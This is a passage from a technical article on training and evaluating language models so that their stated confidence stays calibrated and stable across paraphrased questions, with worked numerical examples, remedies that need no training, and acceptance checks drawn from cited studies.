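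| Weight of the penalty | Best report, wording A | Best report, wording B | Gap | Calibration error under each wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.100 |

The model's stated confidence becomes steadier but less calibrated. With a weight of 1, the model understates its confidence by nearly seven points under wording A and overstates it by the same amount under wording B.

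The conflict arises because the model gives different answers under the two wordings, and more of them are wrong under B. If training also made the answers consistent, so that the model was right 80% of the time under both, it could state 80% both times without penalty. Rewards for consistent answers could therefore help stabilise confidence even though they don't depend on it.

A simpler solution is to apply the penalty only to confidence in a fixed claim, such as "the Suez Canal opened in 1869". The claim is equally true under every neutral rewording, so the best confidence to report is the same for all of them and the penalty doesn't conflict with calibration. This approach would also avoid penalising a model for giving different confidence to 1869 and 1859.

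A penalty on disagreement between paraphrases can't be the whole objective, because a model can minimize it by ignoring the question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using only this kind of penalty to train a model that answers questions about medical images. The model learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding an accuracy term with equal weight fixed this. A model trained only to keep its stated confidence stable could similarly give the same number for every question, and a Brier term would discourage that.

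A plausible method would combine these parts, though nobody seems to have tested it. The developer would sample responses to several wordings of each question, reward them as RLCR does, and subtract a penalty for differences in confidence about the same claim. The training data would also need rival answers and loaded rewordings, for which confidence should differ.

### Remedies without training

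The simplest remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and average the results. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a version that answers the original question and each paraphrase separately, then averages the token-level confidence. If the answer changes between wordings, say from 1869 to 1859, the average mixes confidence in two different answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) avoids this by selecting one answer and averaging the model's confidence in it over five wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that drawing samples across paraphrases instead of from one prompt improved calibration on question answering.

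Averaging reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with five wordings, confidence in the answer 1869 averaged 0.84, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.139 over all possible wordings. The average of five wordings has a standard error of 0.139 / √5, or about 0.06. If another tester chose five different wordings, their average would typically differ from this one by about 0.09.

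Averaging can also make a calibrated model underconfident. The example of 100 questions near the beginning had a calibration error of zero under both wordings. Averaging the two gives the following:

| Questions | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 80% | 75% |
| 25 | 40% | 60% |

Averaging raises the ECE from zero to 0.10 because the averages are too close to the middle. But it improves the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.154, since the average uses information from both wordings and separates the questions better. Judging the method by ECE alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. A developer with an answer key can correct the remaining calibration error by spreading the averages further from the middle.

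DINCO, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, divides a model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and the alternatives. In an invented example, a model gives 90% to 1869, 45% to 1859 and 15% to 1871. These add up to 150%, so the normalised confidence in 1869 is 90 / 150, or 60%. If another wording lowered all three by a fifth, to 72%, 36% and 12%, the result would still be 60%. If it lowered only the confidence in 1869, from 90% to 65%, the result would be 65 / 125, or 52%, so normalising would reduce the gap between the two wordings from 25 points to eight.

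The full DINCO method uses five rival answers and combines the result with agreement among five samples. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it had an ECE of 0.089 and an AUROC of 0.786. A measure based on the probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.263 and an AUROC of 0.800, so DINCO was better calibrated but no better at ranking. These figures don't measure how the normalised confidence responds to rewording. The example suggests that the response depends on whether a new wording affects all the rival answers equally.

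Both remedies give the user a better number without changing the model. Someone who asks the model directly will still get a stated confidence of 90% with one wording and 65% with another. A developer can use the remedies to produce training targets, but not to test the model's own honesty.

### Acceptance checks

A lower spread in stated confidence across wordings isn't enough to show that training has worked. In this invented example, a developer trains a model with a penalty for stating different confidence levels when the same question is reworded, then compares it with the original model.

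| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across wordings used in training | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation across new wordings | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gap in confidence between the best answer and a rival | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Confidence in 1869 after a reliable source says 1859 | 35% | 76% |

The first row looks like a success, but the developer should reject this model because of the other four.

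The improvement has to extend to rewordings that differ in kind from the training ones, because paraphrases written by one model tend to share a style. Pinneri and Louizos tested their guard models on responses rewritten as Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains carried over. Label changes became rarer in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and score range, but more common in the other four. For the larger Granite Guardian, label changes among responses originally rated as clearly safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A developer should therefore reserve whole types of rewording for testing, including some written by people, and report the results for each type separately.

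**Sensitivity.** In the example, training reduces the spread across training wordings from 0.12 to 0.02, but it also reduces the gap between rival answers from 0.60 to 0.10. The spread is a fifth of the gap both before and after, so training has only moved the numbers closer together. In one case from Xia and colleagues, a variant of token-level confidence gave 1.00 to "concave lens", "concave" and the wrong answer "convex", so its scores were perfectly stable but useless for telling the right answer from the wrong one.

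A stability score can't detect confidence that is consistently too low. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) includes a classifier, trained for only 50 steps, that was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 26%. Its confidence hardly changed when the researchers altered the input, so its consistency scores were about 0.94. Only comparing its confidence with its accuracy showed that it was underconfident.

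Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* compares Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human preferences. The calibration error of its sampled confidence fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. A developer needs both measures, for new questions as well as new wordings.

**Willingness to update.** The failure in the last row of the table is the easiest to miss, because a model that ignores everything in the prompt except the question will do very well on neutral rewordings. If a model is 80% confident in an answer and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it, its confidence should fall to 31%. The original model came close to this figure, but the trained model's confidence barely changed.

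*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a side effect of training models to keep a correct answer when a user objects without evidence. On one set of questions, the training made Llama-3.1 give in to such objections 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given genuine evidence. Training only on cases with good evidence often had the opposite effect. Developers should therefore include both kinds of case in the training data and test them separately. The test prompts should state how reliable each source is, so that there is a correct amount for the model's confidence to change.
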